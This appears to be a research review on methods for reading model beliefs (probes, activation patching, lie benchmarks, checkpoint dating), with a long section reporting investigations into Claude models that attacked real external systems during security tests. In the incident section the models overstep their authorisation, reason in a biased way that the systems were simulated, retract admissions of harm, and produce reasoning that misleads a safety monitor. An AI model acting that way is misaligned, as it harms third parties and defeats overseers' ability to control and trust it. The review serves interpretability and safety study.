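Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether negated statements about cities and countries were true. In the base models (those with pretraining only), probes at the last token before the answer separated true from false statements perfectly. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also answered perfectly, but the answers of several others were much worse than their probes. On a measure where 0 is chance and anything above 4 is almost perfect, OLMo 2 scored 0.63 on a set of 300 pairs. Apertus scored −0.87, meaning it tended to favour "true" more for the false statements than for the true ones. Both models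 answered "False" almost every time.

Researchers can test what information a model uses by changing its activations and seeing whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run two versions of a model, or one model on two prompts, and copy the activations at chosen positions from one run into the other, which then continues as usual. Laubrock took activations from fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, at the tokens after the statement and halfway up the network, and copied them into the base models. OLMo 2's score rose from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15, about as high as the fine-tuned versions scored. The upper layers of the base models could evidently use the information once it reached them in a suitable form.

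Researchers can also push the activations along the direction that separates true from false, which is called steering. In Laubrock's fine-tuned models, this moved the answers towards the correct one more than pushing in control directions did. It had no reliable effect in the base models.

For the June 2025 answer, suppose a probe finds a sign of Merz's election in the activations just before the model writes "Olaf Scholz". The investigator can remove that component of the activations and let the model finish. If the probability of "Olaf Scholz" stays at 0.85, the model was probably not using the information. If it rises to 0.97, the information was making "Merz" more likely, but not enough to change the answer. As a control, the investigator can remove a random component of the same size.

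Patching may show no effect at a given layer because later tokens have already copied the information in lower layers. In OLMo 2, the activations at the statement carried 82% of the fine-tuned model's improvement at layer 12 but none from layer 20 onwards, by which point the information had moved to later tokens. An investigator who tested only layer 20 would have missed it. Patched models can also behave in ways that neither original model does, as some of Laubrock's did on a different task. Testing many layers and patching in both directions is safest.

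### How much do models know without saying it?

*Inside-Out* remains the most direct attempt to measure this for stored facts. The researchers took about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and had another language model mark them. They compared K scores based on the model's visible probabilities with those from a linear probe. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each.

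The probe gave the higher K for all three models and all four kinds of fact. It exceeded the best visible score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In the Volvo example, it ordered all eight pairs correctly. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

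Villuri and colleagues doubt that most such knowledge is hidden. They asked a small Qwen model to judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them false, and it answered "yes" to every one. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the model's scores for "yes" and "no" contained most of the same information. "Yes" always scored higher, and the margin was larger when the conclusion was valid. The margin alone gave an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage in AUC over these scores shrank to 0.008.

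This doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, which compared its probe with visible probabilities and still found a gap. The tasks also differ, since the logic puzzles include all the necessary information in the prompt, while the factual questions rely on knowledge stored in the weights. Still, the result suggests that an investigator should check the probabilities of "Merz" and "Scholz" first, and train a probe only if those are inconclusive.

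Villuri and colleagues raise another problem for studies in which the model writes its own answers. When they asked models to write out conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. This is probably less of a concern for *Inside-Out*, where all the answers are short names. Calderon and colleagues offer another explanation for hidden knowledge, suggesting that the model would state the facts if asked in the right context. Under either explanation, an investigator would conclude that the fact was in the weights.

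A probe may also detect what the model is about to say instead of what it knows. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used one probe for whether a mathematical problem can be solved and another for whether the model will say it can. The two probes used different directions in the activations, and what the model would say was easier to detect. Labeling training examples by the model's own answers may therefore produce a probe for what the model will say rather than what it knows.

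### Asking for the belief behind a statement

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's false statement was a lie by comparing its answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of their 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as an instruction to protect an employer's reputation. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief and count a statement that contradicts it as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, they record that the model has "no belief" and don't count its statement as a lie.

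Among the models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but did not lie less. Automatic and human marking agreed on 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its statement had been true, its replies matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases.

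The method assumes that the model has the same belief in both conversations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* disputes this. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so through most attempts to talk it out of the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere. The method could also mistake an honest answer for a lie in the chancellor example. If the operator's instructions set the date as March 2024, "Olaf Scholz" is an honest answer, whatever the model says in a neutral conversation. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offered new evidence for the false claim, but a prompt can change a belief without offering evidence.

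Some false statements are part of a story. In one MASK example, the model plays a guard who has concealed a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller-style scene in which the guard snaps to attention. The benchmark would mark this as dishonest, though the model may have treated the whole exchange as fiction.

A deeper objection is that the neutral question may create the belief it is supposed to reveal. A model might write a whole reply without forming a belief about whether a claim is true, and form one only when asked. *BeliefScope* (2026) cites earlier studies in which answers and stated probabilities changed depending on how researchers asked for them. Ren and colleagues repeat the neutral question, which rules out purely random answers but not an answer that the question itself reliably produces.

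An investigator who has the saved weights can partly avoid this problem by restoring the run at the moment of the disputed statement, making several copies, and asking each a different question, so that no question affects the answer to another. They can also apply a probe to the recorded text before asking anything. If the probe and the later answers agree, the finding depends less on the questions, provided the probe has passed tests on similar text.

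### Does a probe still work on another checkpoint?

An investigator who has the original weights can train a probe on them directly. Using the same probe to compare the original model with neighbouring checkpoints often works, and it avoids the differences, unrelated to the models, that come from training a new probe for each checkpoint. However, reuse fails in some important cases.

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another system's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set and 0.053 on another. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that truth directions were very similar in base models and their chat versions, while the refusal direction transferred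 poorly. Probes can also remain useful through much of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained at step 200,000 to predict whether OLMo 3 would get a task right still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. A second type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

How well a probe transfers between models depends on where in the text it is applied. Laubrock trained probes to tell human from AI writing and moved them between base and chat models. The probes lost almost no performance on the tokens of the text itself, but they lost a good deal in the upper layers at the final token, where the model produces its answer. A probe meant for several checkpoints should therefore be applied to the statement about Merz rather than to the final token before the reply.

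When a reused probe performs worse, the cause may be the probe or a change in the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained truth probes on unmodified models and applied them to versions fine-tuned on invented documents. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to between 0.65 and 0.83, depending on the method and stage of training. On Llama 3.3 70B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.83. But the fine-tuning also made the models more likely to treat made-up companies and people as real, so part of the drop may reflect a real change in the models.

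Training a second probe on the later checkpoint helps separate these explanations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe trained only at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the drop therefore came from using an old probe. The rest could mean that the information had faded or had taken a form a linear probe can't read.

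## Testing what a model believed about its situation

An agent forms beliefs about its own situation during a run, from the prompt and whatever its tools return, whereas a fact such as the name of the German chancellor is stored in the weights and stays the same from run to run. The 2026 security tests led to an unusually thorough attempt to reconstruct such beliefs. Anthropic had given Claude models hacking exercises against fictional companies and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In four incidents, the models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had the original weights and the transcripts, so its researchers could question the models, edit the transcripts and read the activations.

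### Two accounts of the same runs

On 30 July, a week after the company began its review, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents to the models' false belief that the systems they found were part of a simulation. It said the models believed this "arguably reasonably", given the information in the prompt. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

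A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed "motivated reasoning" among the causes. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the July account. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now saw biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

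A model that writes "this is a simulation" while acting on a real system may be sincerely mistaken. It may have reached that belief through biased reasoning, in which case it would have judged the same evidence differently if less had depended on the answer. The statement may also be insincere, meaning that the model's internal state represents the system as real.

The models also made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model of similar ability both wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. For Opus 4.7, the proposition to test is "I have permission to attack this system", and evidence about whether the system was real is barely relevant to that.

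### Reading the written reasoning

The Mythos 5 transcript contains almost 1,900 actions, each preceded by a passage of reasoning. Anthropic sorted these passages by how the model treated the latest tool output. The model described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in 27%. It clearly called the evidence real only three times, or about 1%. In one of those three passages, it remarked that a security check looked like the real internet. In the next passage, it wrote that going ahead on the real internet would be wrong, then said it was fairly confident that this was a simulation. Its reasons included the 2026 date on the systems and security certificates it did not recognise, both of which were genuine.

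The researchers then showed each output by itself to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real, so the same model could evidently identify the evidence when it was shown without the rest of the run.

The comparison is not quite fair to the original run. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, and they had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. That prompt justified some initial doubt, but the doubt should have worn off. Suppose it left a 1% chance that the internet was real, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Ten independent outputs would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000:

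(1 / 99) × 1,024 ≈ 10.3

This gives a probability of about 91%, but the calculation assumes that the outputs are independent evidence. Someone who builds a convincing replica of the internet would make all of them look real. A model that takes this possibility seriously therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test that a replica would fail. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test. In five passages it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but never while considering a harmful action.

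The internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens investigating whether its situation was real and found evidence on both sides, including replies that came back implausibly fast for a real connection. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, while a separate instance labelled 66% as real. The researchers replayed the deliberation, and in 75% of replays the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a chance result.

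A model's written reasoning does not always include everything that influenced it, and training could make it less complete. If a developer penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, the model might learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. An investigator who relies on written reasoning should therefore find out whether the developer ever penalised it during training.

The reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. An automatic monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as harmless. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. It is probably worth reading any such transcript once for the actions alone.

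### Asking questions in the middle of a run

To find out what a model would have said at a given moment, the researchers cut the transcript there, inserted a question from a human and sampled the answer. They asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Just after it chose its plan (about action 70) | up to about 88% |
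| Until about action 170 | around 60% |
| About action 250 | about 15% |
| From the first compaction (about action 870) | near zero |
| After the second compaction (about action 1,690) | about 40%, then around 30% |

Compaction replaces the long record of a run with a summary to free space for new text. The acknowledgements almost disappeared, then partly returned when the summary changed, even though the weights stayed the same and the evidence that the internet was real kept growing. The high figure near the start is the most damaging because it suggests the model committed to the plan while able to say that real people might suffer.

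The answers also depended on factors unrelated to the truth. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note that no operator would read. The rate was 13% right after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Anthropic infers that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report. This inference seems hasty, because the challenge may have changed what the model believed,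 or the model may have had no settled estimate before it was asked for one. The direction of the revision does look suspicious, since nothing in the question was evidence for a simulation.

Models also often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?", and a leading question can suggest its answer. Opus 4.7 agreed 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the permission did not cover one. The internal research model conceded at least some bias in every answer, after the questioner had described the bias to it. Sokol and colleagues talked models out of basic facts through social pressure alone, so concessions to leading questions are weak evidence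 of what either model believed beforehand.

### Changing the evidence and running again

Resampling avoids some of these problems because it measures what the model does. The researchers went back to two points in the Mythos 5 transcript, one before the model had done anything harmful and one where it was about to commit to its plan. They edited the preceding tool output to make the environment look more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

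At the later point, realism cues raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. Whichever cues it saw, it went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs at the later point and 74–89% at the earlier one. When the researchers added a question about real-world impact, the model acknowledged such impact in 17% of runs with realism cues, 10% without edits and 3% with signs of fakery, though the uncertainty on these figures is wide.

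Only an unmistakable statement had a large effect. After a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Another experiment suggests why weaker evidence failed. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent actions outweigh what it has read.

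The other two models responded differently. The internal research model had eventually recognised a real company's name and broken off its attack, which Anthropic's July account treated as a hopeful sign. From the same point, only 5.5% of resampled runs stopped within ten actions. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 would be

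1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

but if the decisions depend on one another, as they may well do, the model could continue indefinitely. With a fictitious company name the rate fell to zero. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's next passage of reasoning themselves. An opening that declared the environment real stopped every run, one that declared it simulated stopped none, and a neutral one stopped 14%. When the instructions offered the model a penalty-free way to abandon a broken task, it took it every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone.

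The edits indicated that Opus 4.7's belief about whether access was allowed mattered more than its belief about whether the company was real. It acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unedited runs and in 67% when a domain record showed an established business. A banner on the system forbidding unauthorised access cut this to 23%, and in almost all of those runs the model only read from the system, without altering or probing anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

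All these runs continued from a transcript that already contained misbehaviour, and a Claude model made up the later tool outputs because nobody could safely restore the internet connection. A second language model graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects every condition alike.

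### The UK experiments

Outside researchers have run similar experiments on another incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an unknown connection cannot explain this case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the Institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

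To test what the model believed about its situation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary that the model would have worked from after a compaction. These indicated that the software project maintainer the model was about to attack was a real person with no part in the test. In some copies of the run, they asked the model about the maintainer. In others, they let it continue with invented tool results.

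After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. These results look worse than Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the original route. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while the UK team put its warning in a summary of earlier work.

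The gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI. These models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would cause real harm. But the result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

The team also listed 15 kinds of argument that it considered plainly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. Mythos 5 made invalid arguments more often than any other model tested. Every invalid argument the team identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion.

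### Reading the activations

If a model's statements were insincere, its activations might show it. Anthropic looked for this with two tools, a natural language autoencoder and the template lens (T-lens). An autoencoder learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is ordinary text, so a researcher can feed in an activation and read a paragraph describing it. The simpler T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word, such as "perhaps", across a large body of text.

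Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description included something being real, though nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. The template lens showed words of uncertainty slightly more often where the model was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in comparable passages (8.2%).

These signals are weak. Natural language autoencoders can confabulate, fluently describing something the activation does not contain. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, the agent had confirmed "a real Stripe Checkout page", which might mean only that the payment page had loaded and worked. A good control would be to run the autoencoder on exercises where the systems were simulated and count how often "real" appears in the descriptions.

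The researchers also searched for descriptions of rationalising in the answers to their questions. They counted an answer only if, for at least ten tokens, at least three of five descriptions mentioned rationalising. Of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) met this threshold. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but this may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

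The results for the internal research model include a better comparison. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, and in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 carried the rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Ten cases are few, and the tools gave no sign that the model was hiding doubts, except at one point in the original transcript where it was finding reasons to carry on.

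### Error, bias or insincerity?

There are reasons to start by assuming that a model was sincerely mistaken about its situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone does not establish misalignment, and that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's prompt was false, and clearly stating the truth changed what the models did. In 150 simulated re-creations of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, but never when its reasoning accepted that both the systems and the people were real. However, the re-creations really were simulated, so the model's belief in those runs was correct, not mistaken.

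The resampling results are hard to explain as sincere error. If Mythos 5 found the attack acceptable only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks, and it did not. The results could still fit sincere error if the model wrote "this might be real" while believing a simulation was much more likely. That would not explain the UK runs, in which the model wrote outright that an attack would harm a real person.

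Biased reasoning fits more of the evidence. It accounts for the gap between 79% and 1%, the one-sided errors in the UK study and the fading acknowledgements as the run went on. The internal research model's behaviour counts against a simpler explanation, at least for that model, which is that it anchored on the original prompt and kept going from habit, with no pull towards the task. When it had unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never attacked them but always looked for other targets that might be simulated, and it gave up readily once the rules allowed it to. The need to finish the task apparently shaped its conclusions.

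The main evidence for insincerity is the private-note effect and the 44 passages. However, Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and 190 of the 234 passages carried no "real" signal. Biased reasoning is therefore the best-supported explanation of the Mythos 5 run as a whole. The model may still have been insincere at particular moments, since a single explanation need not cover all of its nearly 1,900 actions. The evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 made a careless assumption about permission and almost never examined it.

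### Looking for a cause in training

The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which "motives" drove the behaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate these incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic's own search for a cause in training was inconclusive.

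The researchers had a language model flag training episodes in which the model being trained recognised a constraint, justified ignoring it and then broke it. They compared early, middle and late stages of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Middle | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
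| Late | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The rates did not rise, which suggests that training was not rewarding the habit. Most cases were mild, such as reasoning that the tests would not check a particular rule. Arguments that "this isn't real" made up only 0.5% of the flagged episodes.

A narrower search found behavior closer to the incident. On certain tasks with mock websites and applications, Mythos 5 sometimes justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. It did so in 0.65% of sampled episodes early in training, far more often than the other models checked, and in 0.14% late in training. Its belief that nothing was real was correct in these tasks. Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may make models more likely to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

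The most direct experiment compared two continuations of training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. One was the released Mythos 5, and the other was trained on more exercises that teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The researchers ran each version through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and scored it from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was about 5.2 at the starting checkpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with the extra exercises.

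Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. But the experiment is better evidence for a remedy than for a cause, because the tendency was already stronger at the starting checkpoint than in either continuation and so must have arisen earlier. Mythos 5 also doesn't stand out in the scenario scores. Several older models scored worse, yet they took severely harmful actions in 21–39% of runs re-creating the incidents, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

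Anthropic also suspects that rewards for cheating in flawed training tasks encouraged models to cross boundaries in general. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat attacked a simulation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs. No ordinary Claude model did so. This shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Each model also trained on a different mix of tasks, so comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of one part of the training.

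### Other models on the same transcripts

Anthropic showed nine Claude models the same transcripts, as though each had produced them, and asked about the decisive moments. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23% of answers. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, admitted it in nearly all answers, as did Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 also said most often that the systems were real, in about 65% of answers on that transcript, while Mythos 5 was among the models that said so least often. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, in which the original model had called the target real, nearly every model agreed.

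The models' next actions varied just as much. From the point of commitment in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But from the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always proceeded.

If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 and kept only Mythos 5.1, an investigator who asked Mythos 5.1 about the run would have received a frank admission of bias that Mythos 5 mostly refused to give. That admission may well be an accurate reading of the transcript, and a later model can be useful for such readings, as an outside expert might be. But it is not evidence of what Mythos 5 believed, because Mythos 5.1 answers from its own weights and has only the written record of the run. Even fresh instances of Mythos 5 were unreliable guides to what the instance in the incident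 had believed, since they recognised as real most of the evidence that it had explained away.

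## Dating knowledge with saved checkpoints

If nobody kept the original model, checkpoints from earlier and later in its training may survive. An investigator can give each checkpoint the same test for a fact and look for two consecutive checkpoints with different results. The model learned the fact, or stopped being able to produce it, between those two checkpoints.

### Bracketing a fact

Suppose a developer trained one model on fresh web text through 2025 and saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.) The version that answered "Olaf Scholz" existed at step 45,000 and was not saved. The investigator asks each checkpoint 100 times, in varied wordings, how many ballots parliament needed to elect a chancellor in May 2025. They also record the log probability each checkpoint assigns to the last words of "Parliament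 elected Merz on the second ballot". All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Correct answers out of 100 | Log-probability of "second ballot" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −5.0 |
| 10,000 | 11 | −5.1 |
| 20,000 | 8 | −4.9 |
| 30,000 | 61 | −1.3 |
| 40,000 | 68 | −1.0 |
| 50,000 | 12 | −3.0 |
| 60,000 | 57 | −1.4 |
| 70,000 | 63 | −1.1 |

With n answers and a true success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 61 correct out of 100, that is about 5 percentage points. The rise from 61 to 68 could easily be due to chance, but the jump from 8 to 61 is more than nine times the standard error of the difference. The model learned the fact between steps 20,000 and 30,000, could no longer answer by step 50,000, and could again by step 60,000. Comparing each of 154 checkpoints with the next at the usual 5% level would produce about eight false alarms even if nothing had changed,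 so any apparent change is worth retesting.

If the developer also saved a copy every 1,000 steps between 20,000 and 30,000, the investigator can narrow the interval to 1,000 steps in at most four more tests, by testing the middle copy and then the middle of whichever half contains the change. But halving works only when the model's knowledge of the fact changed once. Someone who tested the two ends of the table first, and then steps 40,000, 20,000 and 30,000, would correctly date when the model learned the fact but never test step 50,000. They would probably conclude that the original model could have answered the question. The investigator should therefore test every checkpoint in the table before halving an interval.

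The last column shows that the fact was only partly lost by step 50,000. The log-probability had kept half of its gain up to step 40,000, since (−3.0 + 5.0) / (−1.0 + 5.0) = 0.5. The checkpoints on either side of the original model both held some trace of the fact, so the original model's weights probably did too. The table can't show whether the original model could have answered the question.

### How facts arrive and fade

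Outsiders can try this on open training runs. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 checkpoints for each model size, from random weights to 300 billion tokens of training. Most are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. For OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute also released the order of the training data and the internal state of the training algorithm, so anyone with enough computing power can resume training from a checkpoint.

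Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used saved checkpoints to track how a model learns individual facts. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed training from checkpoints saved at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and added the passages to the normal data. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. The researchers tracked the log-probability of key words in 1,800 test sentences.

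It rose sharply after each exposure and then sank. To measure the sinking, they calculated the share of the gain that was left t steps after the last peak, in the same way as the 50% above:

R(t) = (ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

where ℓ is the log-probability. R fell by roughly the same amount each time t grew tenfold:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log(t₂ / t₁)

For exact recall in the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases, so the model forgot more slowly when the wording varied. If the next mention of a fact comes too late, the model has lost the earlier gain and never accumulates enough to state the fact. Chang and colleagues think this is why models fail to learn rare facts however long they train. Models were no better at picking up a new fact late in pretraining than early on.

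Widely spaced checkpoints miss most of this movement. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) shows that after OLMo 2 7B saw a text once, its cross-entropy on that text (lower means likelier) dropped from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then stayed between 2.50 and 2.55 for most of the next 175. A test at Pythia's spacing would usually detect only the effect that remained after this low point.

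Behaviour can also stay flat while the model is changing. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and found that they learned in three stages. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common in general. Their performance then plateaued for a period nearly proportional to the number of people, during which they knew almost nothing about any individual. They learned facts about individuals, such as where each person was born, only after this plateau.

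During the plateau, the models were building the attention patterns that carry a person's name to the place where the answer is needed. The researchers showed this by copying attention patterns from saved checkpoints of one model into a new one. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it.

Models also learn different kinds of knowledge at different times. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked 16,239 multiple-choice questions through the checkpoints of six open models. They sorted the questions using eight other models, each trained on web pages from a single year between 2017 and 2024. Questions whose likelihood varied a lot across the yearly models started level with the steadier ones and finished 7.3 points ahead, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.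 Much of that lead reflects how hard the questions were, and the strictest adjustment reduced it to 1.4 points. A rising average score is also weak evidence of when a model learned any one fact. The eight yearly models could serve as controls in the chancellor case, because none of them trained on pages from 2025.

### Facts that disappear and return

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced a gap like the one at step 50,000 in the table without showing the model the old facts again. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, using a separate list of home towns and employers for each group. Then they trained it only on new people, with answers from the second list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined.

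The early updates all push the activations in one direction, towards the new answers, which masks the old ones. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared push interferes, and training removes it. When the researchers subtracted the shared push from the model's scores, the slow erosion remained but the collapse disappeared, so the facts had been in the weights throughout.

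They found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts concerned invented people. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, the model never recovered the old ones unaided. In both cases, recall of the old facts rose slightly before it fell, because training on documents full of facts made the model more likely to continue a sentence with an answer than in some other way. A higher score can therefore come from a change in style. Control questions on unrelated facts would help detect this, since a change in style should raise those scores too.

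Questioning checkpoints can also date the loss of a fact too early. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if the training had repeated each fact in fixed sentences, and 46% if it had used varied examples. In 54 cases from the fixed-sentence training, the model failed every question about a fact, yet the median case kept 69% of the log-probability gained from training on that fact.

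An investigator also cannot rely on the developer's training curves. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with a billion weights was trained for 100 passes over the same documents. Its recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its average prediction of the text kept improving and later levelled off. Overall accuracy can also hide changes, because a model that gains 15 facts out of 100 and loses 15 others keeps the same score. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts the gains and losses separately.

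### Following features and circuits

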